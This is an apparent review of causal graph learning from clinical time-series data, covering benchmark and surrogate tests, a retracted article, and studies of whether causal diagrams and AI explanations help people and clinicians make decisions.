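Strobl shows that independence tests alone can't establish the arrowheads in a mixture, so CIM takes them from time order and other prior knowledge. On an edge between cough at week one and cough at week four, the arrowhead at week four reflects only that week four came later. The tails are more informative. For example, if cough at admission predicts cough at week four only through cough at week one, CIM can put a tail at the week-one end of that edge.

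In simulations with 64 variables and 2,000 observations, CIM found more of the true causal relationships than PC, FCI and two related methods, and fewer false ones than PC. The simulated data came from mixtures of DAGs, which CIM was designed to handle.

### What the 80% rule guarantees

To find stable edges, Abdollahi and colleagues ran CIM on 50 random subsamples, each containing 90% of the patients, and kept the edges that appeared in at least 80% of the runs. The procedure resembles stability selection, which Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, introduced with a limit on the expected number of false selections:

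E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1) · p).

Here V is the number of false edges that pass, q is the average number of edges the algorithm selects, p is the number of possible edges and π is the required share of runs. With 2,000 possible edges, 100 selected on average and π = 0.8, an average of at most 8.3 false edges should pass.

The limit applies to subsamples with half of the data, but the COVID-19 subsamples have 90%. Any two of them share at least 89% of their patients, so an accidental pattern in the full dataset will appear in most of them. For a single test at the 1% level, the 80% rule with these subsamples is roughly equivalent to testing the full data at the 0.3% level. With half-size subsamples, the equivalent level would be about 0.0007%, which would remove far more false edges but also more true ones.

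Even with half-size subsamples, the limit requires every false edge to have the same chance of selection. *Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) describes the assumptions as "unachievable in practice". Health records violate the equal-chance assumption because an unmeasured confounder makes some false edges much more likely to be selected than others. *Variable selection with error control* (2011) restates the guarantee as a limit on how many rarely selected variables get through. This guarantee doesn't cover a confounded edge, which may be selected in every subsample.

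### The main edges and the follow-up analyses

The clearest pattern in the COVID-19 graph was that symptoms persisted. Cough, shortness of breath, fatigue, weight loss and loss of smell each had an edge to the same symptom at a later time point. Blood urea nitrogen had an edge to death. Several drugs, including heparin and interferon-β, had edges to intensive care admission, and the antibiotic ceftriaxone had a two-headed edge to death.

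Abdollahi and colleagues then examined selected edges with regression models. Patients who were short of breath at admission had 3.03 times the odds of being short of breath one week after discharge. For cough, the odds ratio was 4.09. These results are plausible, but they don't test the graph independently because the regressions used the same patients. The result for weight loss makes little sense. Its odds ratio of 0.18 suggests that patients with weight loss at week one were less likely to have it at week four, and its confidence interval (0 to 3.52) is inconsistent with its p-value of 0.003.

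A higher total dose of ceftriaxone was associated with lower mortality. The odds ratio was 0.914 before adjustment, 0.897 after adjustment for severity, and 0.835 with generalised propensity scores, which reweight patients so that those on different doses have similar recorded characteristics.

Survival time could produce the same result. Suppose every patient receives 1 gram a day and the drug does nothing. Someone who dies on day three has received 3 grams, while someone who goes home on day seven has received 7, so the larger dose appears protective. Of the 163 deaths in the study, 159 happened in hospital. Propensity scores can't correct this if the dose depends on how long the patient survived. Abdollahi and colleagues recognise the problem and reject the conclusion that ceftriaxone saves lives.

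Taken literally, the two-headed edge between ceftriaxone and death means that the drug does not affect mortality, so the follow-up would have no effect to estimate. Abdollahi and colleagues instead interpret such edges as likely confounding by indication and suggest that further adjustment might still reveal an effect.

The intensive care analysis has a similar timing problem. Higher doses of heparin and interferon-β were associated with longer stays, but patients who stay longer have more time to receive doses.

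Three drugs seemed to affect later symptoms until the team applied propensity scores:

| Drug and symptom | Odds ratio before adjustment (95% interval) | With propensity scores |
|---|---|---|
| Methylprednisolone, diarrhoea at week 4 | 1.000 (1.000–1.001) | 1.05 (0.75–1.47) |
| Aspirin, fever at week 1 | 1.15 (1.01–1.27) | 1.15 (0.57–2.30) |
| Caltera, nausea or vomiting at week 4 | 1.03 (1.00–1.05) | 1.08 (0.89–1.31) |

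Abdollahi and colleagues conclude that proper adjustment for confounding left no evidence of a meaningful effect of aspirin. That is true, but the adjusted estimates were less precise, not closer to 1 as one would expect if the adjustment had removed confounding. Only about 15 patients had a fever at week one, so the study could not have ruled out a moderate effect.

### What an edge means in each study

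Ferdous and colleagues present CDANs' edges as causal, assuming that time can stand in for every unmeasured confounder. This assumption does not allow for unrecorded differences between patients. Abdollahi and colleagues allow for unmeasured confounders and selection, and describe their findings as hypotheses that need testing in other patients.

Khatibi and colleagues call their edges "causal candidates" and state three conditions for interpreting them this way. Time order must be meaningful, the variables must capture the main confounders that change over time, and an intervention must not alter how the patient is measured. If these conditions fail, they recommend treating the edges as "directed predictive dependencies".

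The third condition is easy to overlook. Someone whose doctor recommends more walking may start wearing a step counter all day, so their recorded steps rise even if they walk no further. In intensive care, starting a vasopressor often means inserting an arterial line, which replaces occasional cuff readings with continuous ones. The blood pressure record then changes because of both the drug and the new measurement method, and a model that compares values before and after treatment can't easily separate the two effects.

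*THCM-CAL* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) builds a graph for each hospital admission from diagnosis codes and short statements that a language model extracts from the notes. It uses the graph to predict the codes for the patient's next admission, and adds a measure of uncertainty, though not for the graph's edges. In MIMIC-III, 30.0% of the ten highest-ranked codes were correct, compared with 24.5% for the best competing model, although several competitors had a higher AUROC.

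Some of the edges reflect medical coding rather than disease. In the paper's example, the statement "recurrent aspiration pneumonia" in a note leads to the code for aspiration pneumonia because a coder assigns it.

The calibration step uses a separate group of patients to choose a probability cutoff, so that the predicted list should include about 90% of the codes that patients actually receive. Coverage was close to this target, at 90.1% in MIMIC-III and 89.7% in MIMIC-IV. This guarantee applies to the codes on average, and the arrows have no comparable error rate. Researchers can check a predicted code against the next admission's record, but calibrating the arrows the same way would require patients whose true causal graphs they already knew.

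## Tests of whether learned graphs can be trusted

Nobody knows a patient's true causal graph, so researchers can't check a learned graph the way they check a prediction of kidney injury, by seeing whether the patient has it a day later. Randomised trials settle only a small share of the possible edges, even for a disease as well studied as diabetes. Most researchers therefore judge a graph by whether its edges make medical sense.

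### Why a plausible edge may still be false

Medical knowledge is more useful for rejecting edges than for confirming them. A doctor who sees an arrow from blood pressure drugs to high blood pressure, as in the diabetes study, knows that something has gone wrong. A plausible arrow is much weaker evidence that the graph is right, because almost any two measurements in intensive care have some physiological connection. The brain haemorrhage paper, for example, reported a link between brain oxygen and intracranial pressure in both directions, and each direction has a good explanation. Low oxygen widens the brain's vessels, which raises the pressure, and high pressure reduces the blood supply, which lowers the oxygen.

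How useful it is to check whether a physiologist can explain each learned edge depends on how often false edges pass. Suppose an algorithm reports 20 edges, of which 10 are true, and a physiologist can explain 95% of the true edges and 80% of the false ones. Then 54% of the edges that pass are true, only slightly more than the 50% before the check. If the physiologist could explain only 20% of the false edges, 83% of the edges that pass would be true.

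Researchers could measure how often clinicians accept false edges by mixing decoys with the learned edges and asking clinicians to judge each one without knowing which are decoys. The decoys should link variables that are correlated in the data, because algorithms tend to report false edges between such variables.

### Simulated data with a known graph

In a simulation, researchers choose a graph, generate data from it and check whether an algorithm recovers the graph. The simulated data often satisfy all the algorithm's assumptions, but health records don't. *CausalCompass* (Yi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore breaks the assumptions one at a time.

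The tests started with two kinds of clean data. In the linear data, each variable is a weighted sum of earlier values plus Gaussian noise. The nonlinear data come from Lorenz-96, a simplified model of the atmosphere. Each dataset had 10 or 15 variables and 500 or 1,000 time steps. The table gives the main results for 10 variables and 1,000 steps.

| Scenario | What the team did to the data | Result |
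|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Added noise with 1.2 times the variance of the signal | Neural networks mostly best |
| Changing noise | Let the size of the noise drift over time | Neural networks mostly best |
| Hidden common causes | Gave about half of all pairs a hidden cause | Neural networks mostly best |
| Missing values | Deleted 40% at random and carried the last value forward | Neural networks mostly best |
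| Mixed data | Turned half of the variables into yes-or-no values | Neural networks mostly best |
| Standardisation | Rescaled each series to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | Most methods unchanged, NTS-NOTEARS much better |
| Min-max scaling | Rescaled each series to run from 0 to 1 | All four neural networks much worse on nonlinear data |
| Trend and season | Added a steady trend and a repeating cycle | Every method much worse on linear data |

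The 11 algorithms included PCMCI, VARLiNGAM, DYNOTEARS, its nonlinear relative NTS-NOTEARS and two forms of Granger test. Four others, cMLP, cLSTM, CUTS and CUTS+, were neural networks. Like cDEEP, they look for the inputs that a network needs to predict each variable. cDEEP's first author also led the work on CUTS and CUTS+.

No algorithm was best in every scenario, but the best one was usually a neural network. To find out why, Yi and colleagues removed parts of cMLP, a neural network method. It did much worse on nonlinear data without its nonlinear layers. Removing its sparsity penalty worsened its results on both linear and nonlinear data, apparently because it no longer suppressed false edges.

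The comparison favours neural networks in one respect, because the team compared the best method of each type, and four of the 11 methods were neural networks, while no other type had more than two. None of the 11 allows for hidden common causes, and the team did not test FCI or its relatives, which do. The networks' success with hidden causes therefore shows only that they did better than other methods that also ignore such causes.

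Yi and colleagues also tuned each algorithm by choosing the settings that best recovered the true graph, which a hospital team does not have. They reached the same main conclusions with one setting per algorithm for all scenarios, but they still needed the true graphs to choose that setting. The neural networks were particularly sensitive to their settings on linear data.

The trend and season results are probably the most relevant to hospitals, because patients recover or deteriorate and many of their measurements follow a daily cycle. Hospital data are also scarcer, since a thousand hourly readings would take six weeks to collect. A real record breaks several assumptions at once. Yi and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general recommendation of neural networks for high-stakes use. They advise checking how a graph changes with the method, settings and data preparation.

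### How the time step changes the graph

The interval between readings is one of those choices. In a study of sampling, Butler and colleagues simulated two signals, x and y, in which x affects y after about 50 samples. A Granger test with a lookback window shorter than 50 samples could not reliably detect the effect. Transfer entropy, a related measure that can also detect nonlinear effects, detected it only when the window length matched the delay.

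The team then fixed the window at five steps and thinned the data by keeping one sample in every k. The Granger test worked best when the thinning brought the delay inside the window, which happens when k is between 10 and 50. The table shows the same arithmetic for an imaginary drug that lowers blood pressure after 50 minutes.

| Time between readings | Delay in steps | Inside a five-step window? |
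|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 50 | No |
| 5 minutes | 10 | No |
| 10 minutes | 5 | Yes |
| 25 minutes | 2 | Yes |
| 60 minutes | Less than 1 | No |

For the same patient and drug, readings every ten minutes would produce an edge in the learned graph, but readings every minute probably would not, even though they contain more information.

A very long window doesn't solve the problem. Butler and colleagues describe a neuroscience study of two brain regions, with readings every millisecond and an expected delay of about eight milliseconds. The estimated effect was strongest with a window of about eight steps and weaker with much shorter or longer ones. A long window also adds many coefficients. With 12 variables and 60 lags, a regression has 720 coefficients for each variable it predicts.

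When the team tested newer machine-learning algorithms, the best combination of window and sampling rate differed between them. Choosing well requires knowing the delay between cause and effect, which is often what researchers hope to learn. They can rerun the analysis with several time steps, but an edge that appears with only one of them may still be real, since an effect may be visible only at that scale. Graphs made with different steps are also hard to compare. The haemorrhage study used one-minute averages and cDEEP used two-hour periods, so researchers can't use either graph to confirm what the other shows about an effect that takes 20 minutes.

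### ITSY and irregular gaps

Within one patient's record, the time between readings also varies. ITSY, the method from Xu and colleagues that fills gaps using its own estimate of the causal model, starts from the equation

X(t) = A · X(t) + B · X(t − 1) + e(t),

where A holds the effects within one time step, B holds the effects from the previous step and e is noise. DYNOTEARS predicts X(t) from the right-hand side, which it can't do properly when X(t) is missing. ITSY avoids this by first solving for X(t):

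X̂(t) = P · X(t − 1), with P = (I − A)⁻¹ · B,

where I is the identity matrix. If the last reading was three steps ago, the algorithm applies P three times.

Suppose a blood marker of inflammation halves every hour, and each unit of it raises the heart rate by 0.8 beats per minute within the same hour. The marker is 10 units above normal at noon, and nobody records anything at one o'clock. ITSY fills in that hour with a marker 5 units above normal and a heart rate 4 beats above normal. For two o'clock, it predicts a marker 2.5 units above normal and a heart rate 2 beats above normal. If the heart rate measured at two o'clock is 3 beats above normal, ITSY uses the error of 1 to adjust the graph, which also changes the values filled in for one o'clock. ITSY never scores its predictions against filled-in values, so it can't improve its score by matching its own guesses. It also reweights the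 errors, because solving for X(t) mixes the noise of different variables.

Xu and colleagues tested ITSY on simulated brain scans with a known graph, after deleting 30% or 50% of the values. The table gives the F1 scores of ITSY and four of the methods they compared it with.

| Method | 5 regions, 30% missing | 10 regions, 30% missing | 5 regions, 50% missing | 10 regions, 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
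| ITSY | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| PCMCI+ | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| CUTS+ | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

ITSY had the highest F1 in every test, although PCMCI+ made fewer total errors (missing, extra and reversed edges) in three of the four. CUTS+, a neural network method, had the lowest F1 with 30% of the data missing, even though neural networks usually came first in CausalCompass. The two teams used different simulators and tuned the algorithms differently, so a high rank in one benchmark is weak evidence that a method will do well elsewhere, including in a hospital.

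ITSY's model is linear and first-order. In a linear model, doubling a cause doubles its effect. Physiology often doesn't work this way. Blood oxygen saturation, for instance, barely changes over a wide range of oxygen pressures but drops steeply below that range. In a first-order model, each value depends only on the current time step and the one before it. With hourly data, the imaginary patient whose inflammation raises creatinine three hours later would not fit this model. Xu and colleagues say that longer delays and nonlinear effects would need new mathematics.

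Long gaps between measurements are a problem even for a patient who fits the model. If a blood value keeps 90% of its distance from normal each hour, only 8% of that distance is left after a day. With one blood test a day, most of the filled values would therefore carry little information about how the patient differed from normal. Xu and colleagues deleted at most 70% of the values in their simulations, always at random. They state that their results "do not establish performance on naturally irregular clinical data".

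### Surrogate tests on real records

A surrogate test uses real records but destroys the relationship that the algorithm is looking for, so any edge the algorithm still finds there is false. In *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs*, Syed (2026) ran this test on 3,442 operations at one hospital, replacing each patient's drug doses and ventilator settings with another patient's. One patient's treatment can't affect another patient's blood pressure, so a correct method should find almost no edges between the two.

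Syed tested 12 methods on 29 relationships whose direction of effect was already known from physics, pharmacology or clinical practice. Nineteen were effects of treatment on the patient, and ten were staff responses to the patient. At a 5% significance level, about 1.5 of the 29 should appear by chance. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Significant with another patient's treatments | Treatment effects after calibration (right sign, wrong sign) | False relationships with random treatment times |
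|---|---|---|---|
| Simple event comparison | 18.3 of 29 | 8, 4 | 7 |
| Granger test on pairs | 14.8 of 24 | 12, 3 | 16 |
| VARLiNGAM | 12.1 of 24 | 15, 0 | 12 |
| PCMCI+ | 3.9 of 28 or 29 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Matched comparison | 2.8 of 29 | 9, 0 | 0 |

The false results probably arise partly because operations follow similar schedules. Near the end of an operation, the anaesthetist reduces the drugs and the patient's blood pressure rises as they wake. One patient's dose changes can therefore correlate with another's blood pressure.

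To correct for this, Syed calibrated each method by subtracting the average estimate from several sets of swapped records. After calibration, no method reported a relationship when given a new set of swapped treatments. Syed then ran a different surrogate test, which kept each patient's own treatment changes but moved them to random times. Nine of the 12 methods still reported between 2 and 16 false relationships. One of the nine was VARLiNGAM, which found the most treatment effects with the right sign. PCMCI+ reported none, but it also found almost no real effects, perhaps because it ran on only 60 operations.

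The choice of surrogate therefore matters. Another common method is to shift one series in time, as the haemorrhage study could have done. Syed warns that this isn't valid for relationships tied to the ventilator's rhythm. A ventilator repeats the same cycle, so the shifted breaths can line up with the originals again.

Calibration also can't correct a link that exists because staff respond to the patient. A faster ventilator rate removes more carbon dioxide. The matched comparison, which pairs moments when staff changed a setting with similar moments when they didn't, found that carbon dioxide fell by 0.69 mmHg one minute after an increase in rate. The Granger test gave the opposite sign, because anaesthetists raise the rate when carbon dioxide is high. A surrogate test that swaps treatments between patients removes both the ventilator's effect and the anaesthetist's reason for adjusting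 it. It can therefore show that the link isn't a coincidence of timing, but not which of the two produced it.

A plausibility check could also miss this error. Many graphs show arrows without signs, and any anaesthetist would accept an arrow from ventilator rate to carbon dioxide, even if the algorithm had drawn it because of the staff's habits.

Syed used calibrated relationships to build a graph for each patient. In surrogate tests, each graph contained an average of 0.06 to 0.10 false relationships between conditions such as low blood pressure and treatments or other conditions. Graphs built from correlations and Granger tests contained 10 to 12. However, the relationships Syed found were not very repeatable. When Syed analysed the two halves of each record separately, 24% of the treatment responses found in the first half reappeared in the second, compared with 16% expected by chance.

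Syed also checked whether a patient's own data were more informative than the population average. For 11 slow responses to drugs and ventilator changes, the first half of a patient's record predicted the second half no better than the average did. But the link between systolic blood pressure and the time a pulse takes to travel from the heart to the finger varied between patients. Each patient's value was fairly stable over the operation, with a correlation of 0.67 between the early and late estimates. One operation contains thousands of heartbeats but only a few changes to each drug.

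These results cast doubt on whether a few hours of routine treatment can reveal how patients differ in their responses to drugs. However, the results come from a single hospital, and no clinician has evaluated the graphs. Syed also points out that repeated doses or the start of anaesthesia might be more informative.

### Graphs learned inside prediction models

*GARLIC* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that predicts death or sepsis in intensive care and, as a by-product, learns a graph of the patient's measurements. Each edge has a weight that controls how much one measurement's recent values contribute to the network's representation of another. Training adjusts the weights to reconstruct the recorded values, predict the outcome and keep the graph sparse.

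GARLIC had the highest AUROC of 16 models on all three datasets, at 0.864, 0.910 and 0.901, compared with 0.849, 0.900 and 0.892 for the best of the other models. But GARLIC's training goals don't require the edges to be causal, and many different sets of weights may predict equally well. In a simplified network that multiplies an encoded heart rate by an edge weight, a weight of 0.4 and an encoded value of 10 give the same product as a weight of 0.2 and an encoded value of 20, so the size of the weight has no fixed meaning.

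For the same reason, stable predictions don't guarantee a stable graph. GARLIC's AUROC had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across five random seeds, which set the network's starting values. Researchers have to compare the graphs themselves to find out whether the same edges appear each time. Stability selection, discussed earlier, varies the patients instead of the seed.

Wang and colleagues tested GARLIC's explanations by deleting half of the values in each record and retraining the network. On one dataset, the AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.856 when they kept the values that GARLIC rated most important. It fell to 0.747 when they kept a random half and to 0.711 when they kept the least important half. This is good evidence that the ratings identify values useful for prediction. However, the pattern of deletions might also reveal something about the original prediction,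 because the original network chose what to delete after processing the whole record, and GARLIC's inputs show which values are missing. The test also removed measurements, not edges, so it provides little evidence about the graph.

Wang and colleagues had "an ensemble of advanced AI proxies" evaluate the graph, and the proxies judged that it agreed well with clinical intuition. They describe this evaluation as preliminary and leave review by medical experts to future work. Plausibility is still weak evidence when AI systems judge it, because a system that knows a lot of physiology may find an explanation for a false edge as easily as a doctor would. Asking the same systems to judge a shuffled version of the graph would show whether they can distinguish it from the learned one.

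Liu, Gong and colleagues (2026) make a more modest claim about a similar kind of graph in *Medical irregular multivariate time series forecasting*. Their network predicts future measurements and builds a new graph for each time interval from recent values and how regularly each variable rises and falls. They say the graph supports prediction and summarises "time-varying associative dependencies". That description fits the evidence, since they tested the forecasts but not the effects of changing any variable.

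### The retraction of DynaGraph

*RETRACTED ARTICLE: DynaGraph* (Mesinovic, Molaei and colleagues, 2026) also described a prediction model that learns graphs that change over time. *npj Digital Medicine* published the article on 16 January 2026 and has since retracted it. The retraction does not concern the 2025 review by Mesinovic, Buhlan and Zhu cited at the start of this report.

In the retraction notice, the editor-in-chief cites concerns that include incorrect statements, inconsistent time intervals, incorrect equations or missing notation, irregularities in the code, and references that do not exist. The authors acknowledged some of the inconsistencies in the content and gave an explanation, but the editor found it unsatisfactory and no longer trusted the article's content or data.

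Two of the authors, Peter Watkinson and Tingting Zhu, agreed with the retraction, with Watkinson replying for both. The other two authors, Munib Mesinovic and Soheila Molaei, did not respond to correspondence about it.

Mesinovic and colleagues had defended the article's graphs partly as plausible. In one example, the ventilator's links to other variables weakened over 24 hours, which they called consistent with a patient coming off the ventilator. That explanation sounds reasonable whether or not the graph is reliable, so readers could not have used it to detect the problems the editor later listed. Mesinovic and colleagues did acknowledge that the method gives no causal guarantees, and that it would take other methods to tell whether sodium affects potassium or kidney dysfunction affects both.

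Because the article was retracted, its graphs and accuracy figures, including its comparisons with 14 other models, should not be used as evidence. The editor objected to the article's content, code and references, and the notice reports no test in which the general approach failed. The retraction therefore does not show that graphs that change over time are impossible to learn, or that similar models are unreliable. To find out whether the approach works, researchers would need to rebuild it from correct equations and working code, then test its graphs on data where the true causal graph is known.

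## Whether causal diagrams improve people's decisions

A correct causal graph can fail to help the person who reads it. Samantha Kleinberg, whose algorithm produced the brain haemorrhage graphs, has studied this with the psychologists Jessecae Marsh, David Lagnado and others. Their participants were members of the public, and the diagrams came from the researchers and published guidance, not from a discovery algorithm. The experiments therefore test whether people can use causal information that is roughly right.

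### Familiar and unfamiliar decisions

*How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments with participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. In the first experiment, 1,718 people advised a new college student who wanted to avoid gaining weight. They could recommend a 30-minute walk every weekend, a healthy diet, avoiding friends, or watching less television. The researchers counted the diet as correct because it was the most direct cause. One group saw only the question, another also read a short text about the causes of weight gain, and a third saw the same information as a diagram.

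Without the extra information, 88.8% of people chose the diet, compared with 82.7% with the text and 80.1% with the diagram. People who said the diagram had helped them were no more accurate than people who said it hadn't.

In the second experiment, participants decided how a man with type 2 diabetes should handle a Friday evening at a fast food restaurant. The best answer was a chicken salad followed by a bike ride. This time the diagram helped, at least for people who did not have diabetes. A third experiment repeated both questions with new participants and showed the same pattern.

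| Question | Participants | Correct without a diagram | Correct with a diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight, experiment 1 | General public | 88.8% | 80.1% |
| Weight, experiment 3 | General public | 89.1% | 77.4% |
| Managing diabetes, experiment 2 | Without diabetes | 69.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, experiment 3 | Without diabetes | 66.9% | 86.6% |
| Managing diabetes, experiment 2 | With type 2 diabetes | 61.5% (of 13) | 50.0% (of 10) |

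Confidence changed in the same direction as accuracy. With the diagram, the share of people who felt very confident fell from 82.6% to 69.5% on the weight question and rose from 41.7% to 68.8% on the diabetes question.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that people who know a subject struggle to combine a diagram with what they already believe. In the fourth experiment, 81.0% of answers given with diagrams were correct on made-up problems about conveyor belts, robots and mind-reading aliens, compared with 65.2% on real questions about diabetes and retirement savings. Participants could evidently read a causal diagram, but the real questions may have been harder.

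The evidence about personal experience is weaker. In the fourth experiment, all seven people with type 2 diabetes who saw no causal information answered correctly, compared with five of the 12 who saw a text or diagram. These groups are too small to support a firm conclusion. On the retirement question, causal information lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 58.0%, and the drop did not depend on whether people had experience investing for retirement.

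The results also fit a simpler explanation: the diagrams differed in how directly they showed the answer. The diabetes diagram was simpler, and the correct answer acted on two of its causes at once. The weight diagram showed several causes, including an indirect one that matched the option of avoiding friends. The share of people choosing that option rose from 0.9% to 4.4%, and the share choosing the weekend walk rose from 9.1% to 14.5%. Some of these people may have made a poor choice by following a correct arrow, and a doctor looking at a full graph of the causes of kidney injury could do the same.

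### How much of a diagram to show

In *Less is more*, Kleinberg and Marsh (2023) tested this explanation by varying how much of a diagram people saw. They recruited US residents through the research recruitment website Prolific. The first experiment used questions about weight, and the second used 12 topics, such as saving money, childhood obesity and buying a house. The full diagrams for these topics had 12 variables and between 12 and 16 arrows. The simple versions kept only the paths that led to the correct answer. In the third experiment, participants saw the full diagram with those paths highlighted in orange.

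| Experiment | No diagram | Relevant paths only | Full diagram, relevant paths highlighted | Full diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, weight | 68.3% | 84.1% | – | 68.1% |
| 2, twelve topics | 59.0% | 72.5% | – | 60.4% |
| 3a, weight | 65.4% | – | 75.7% | 61.5% |
| 3b, twelve topics | 65.8% | – | 81.1% | 65.1% |
| 4, twelve topics | 54.0% | 74.6% | – | 58.6% |

The full diagram was never clearly better than no diagram. Showing only the relevant paths helped every time. Highlighting them worked about as well, although its advantage over no diagram on the weight questions could have been due to chance.

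The fourth experiment also included a "simple plus" diagram with two additional variables and arrows. The additions were correct, and Kleinberg and Marsh chose them partly to help people rule out a wrong answer, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 63.3%, which was not reliably better than with no diagram. They conclude that people mainly struggle to work out which part of a diagram matters for the decision. The highlighting result supports this, because the highlighted and plain diagrams contained the same information.

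In the fifth experiment, 800 people chose how much information to see before each question. They chose the simple diagram 42% of the time, simple plus 23%, no diagram 21% and the full diagram 14%. Accuracy was 80.2% with the simple diagram, 77.0% with simple plus, 69.7% with the full diagram and 64.6% with none. These figures are less reliable for comparing the diagrams because different people chose different ones. But participants who declined a diagram reported the most confidence and were the least accurate, which shows that people can be poor judges of what they need.

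The experiment's results for people with a graduate education are relevant to doctors. This group's accuracy was 65% with the simple diagram and 61% with no diagram, while people with less education reached 78% or 79% with the simple diagram. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest that highly educated people may distrust a diagram that leaves things out, but they did not test this.

A short diagram can also change which cause people act on. In one question about weight, food advertisements affected diet, which in turn affected weight. Without a diagram, 96% of participants recommended changing the diet and 1% recommended skipping the advertisements. When participants saw a diagram of this three-variable chain, 55% chose the diet and 44% the advertisements. Neither answer is strictly wrong, but acting on the first cause is less likely to succeed when each cause produces its effect only some of the time.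 cDEEP's path from chloride through urea nitrogen to circulatory failure has the same form, and it might lead a doctor to treat the chloride.

The main limitation for medical use is that Kleinberg and Marsh knew the correct answer before they drew the simple diagrams, so the diagrams were close to hints. Software on a ward has to choose the relevant edges without knowing which treatment is best. If it picked the variables with the largest effect on the prediction, it might show creatinine for kidney injury, which gives the doctor nothing to act on. Highlighting a false edge would presumably draw as much attention to it as highlighting a true one.

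### How people reasoned with the information

Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025), in *Causal information changes how we reason*, asked 337 US adults to explain their decisions in writing. The participants' average age was 35, and about three-quarters were women. Each person answered four questions about weight, retirement savings and diabetes. For each question, they were randomly shown a diagram, a text or no causal information.

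Accuracy was 61.6% without causal information, 53.5% with text and 50.1% with a diagram. The drop was partly to be expected, because in the 2020 study causal information had already lowered accuracy on two of the four questions.

Participants' written explanations show that they did use the information. Those given information referred more often to what was on the page and relied less on prior knowledge and experience than those given none. Diagrams also led to more causal reasoning. But people in every group considered other factors, such as side effects and whether a plan was realistic. One participant preferred exercise to medication because "we're overmedicating people".

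This change in reasoning may partly explain the worse decisions. Without causal information, people who mentioned prior knowledge, experience or feasibility were more likely to be correct. Among people given a diagram, such reasoning no longer predicted accuracy. Among people given text, those whose beliefs partly matched it did worse, while those whose beliefs did not match it at all did better. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a partial match is hardest because people try to reconcile their beliefs with the text, whereas people who disagree completely can ignore it.

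However, the study was exploratory, and these are correlations between what people wrote and how they answered. Nobody measured how much the participants knew. "Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers' answer. A person who rejects that answer because of side effects may have a good reason that the diagram leaves out, as doctors often do.

### Whether the results carry over to clinicians

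Doctors differ from these participants in ways that could make a causal diagram more or less useful. They have training as well as experience, and the 2020 study suggests the two have different effects. On the retirement question, people who scored higher on a test of financial knowledge made better decisions, but experience alone made no difference. The participants also saw each diagram only once, whereas doctors would use the same display many times and could learn where to look.

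Doctors work in a familiar field and have strong beliefs about it, the conditions in which diagrams did worst. Their expertise may not protect them from bad advice. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which experts rated machine advice as lower in quality than non-experts did, but made similar numbers of errors when the advice was wrong. The lay experiments are a good reason to test simple diagrams on clinicians, but they don't show how large any benefit would be.

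Clinicians respond to advice from AI. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, physicians in a simulated intensive care unit prescribed fluids and vasopressors, then saw an AI system's recommendations. They changed their prescriptions in 105 of 228 trials (46%). If a display makes wrong advice more convincing, patients could receive the wrong treatment.

### Heatmaps and a biased model

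The largest test of explanations on clinicians used images instead of causal graphs. For the study, published in *JAMA* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

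According to The Hospitalist, participants assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, and then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the AI predictions came from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. Half of the participants also saw a heatmap of the X-ray areas that the model had relied on.

| AI prediction | Change in accuracy without heatmap | Change in accuracy with heatmap |
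|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The changes are relative to an accuracy of 73.0% without AI. With the biased model, the heatmaps reduced the loss of accuracy by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A moderate benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not offset the loss of 11.3 points. At these averages, a model with heatmaps would improve overall accuracy only if it was biased in fewer than about a third of cases.

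*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith), the university's account of the study, describes a model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The model's heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, which are irrelevant to pneumonia but common in old age. To detect the bias, a clinician had to notice the bones, work out that they indicated age, and conclude that the model was using it as a shortcut. A causal graph might do better, because an arrow labelled "age" would be easier to understand. But a graph might also make a biased prediction look well reasoned, especially if every arrow was plausible.

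### More favourable results

Some newer studies found that explanations helped. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 US radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. One group worked alone, and the other three received different kinds of output from GPT-4, an older language model. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. A list of five possible diagnoses gave no clear benefit over working alone.

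Some of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice. GPT-4 was correct in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. The advantage remained in an analysis that adjusted for this difference. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, they found no significant effect, though this also removed cases where the format might have mattered most.

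They argue that the reasoning helped radiologists spot errors, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis gives little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice in 30.4% of cases, the bare diagnosis in 30.6%, and the top diagnosis in the list of five in 80.0%. The step-by-step format was therefore much better than the list at helping radiologists reject bad advice, but no better than the bare diagnosis.

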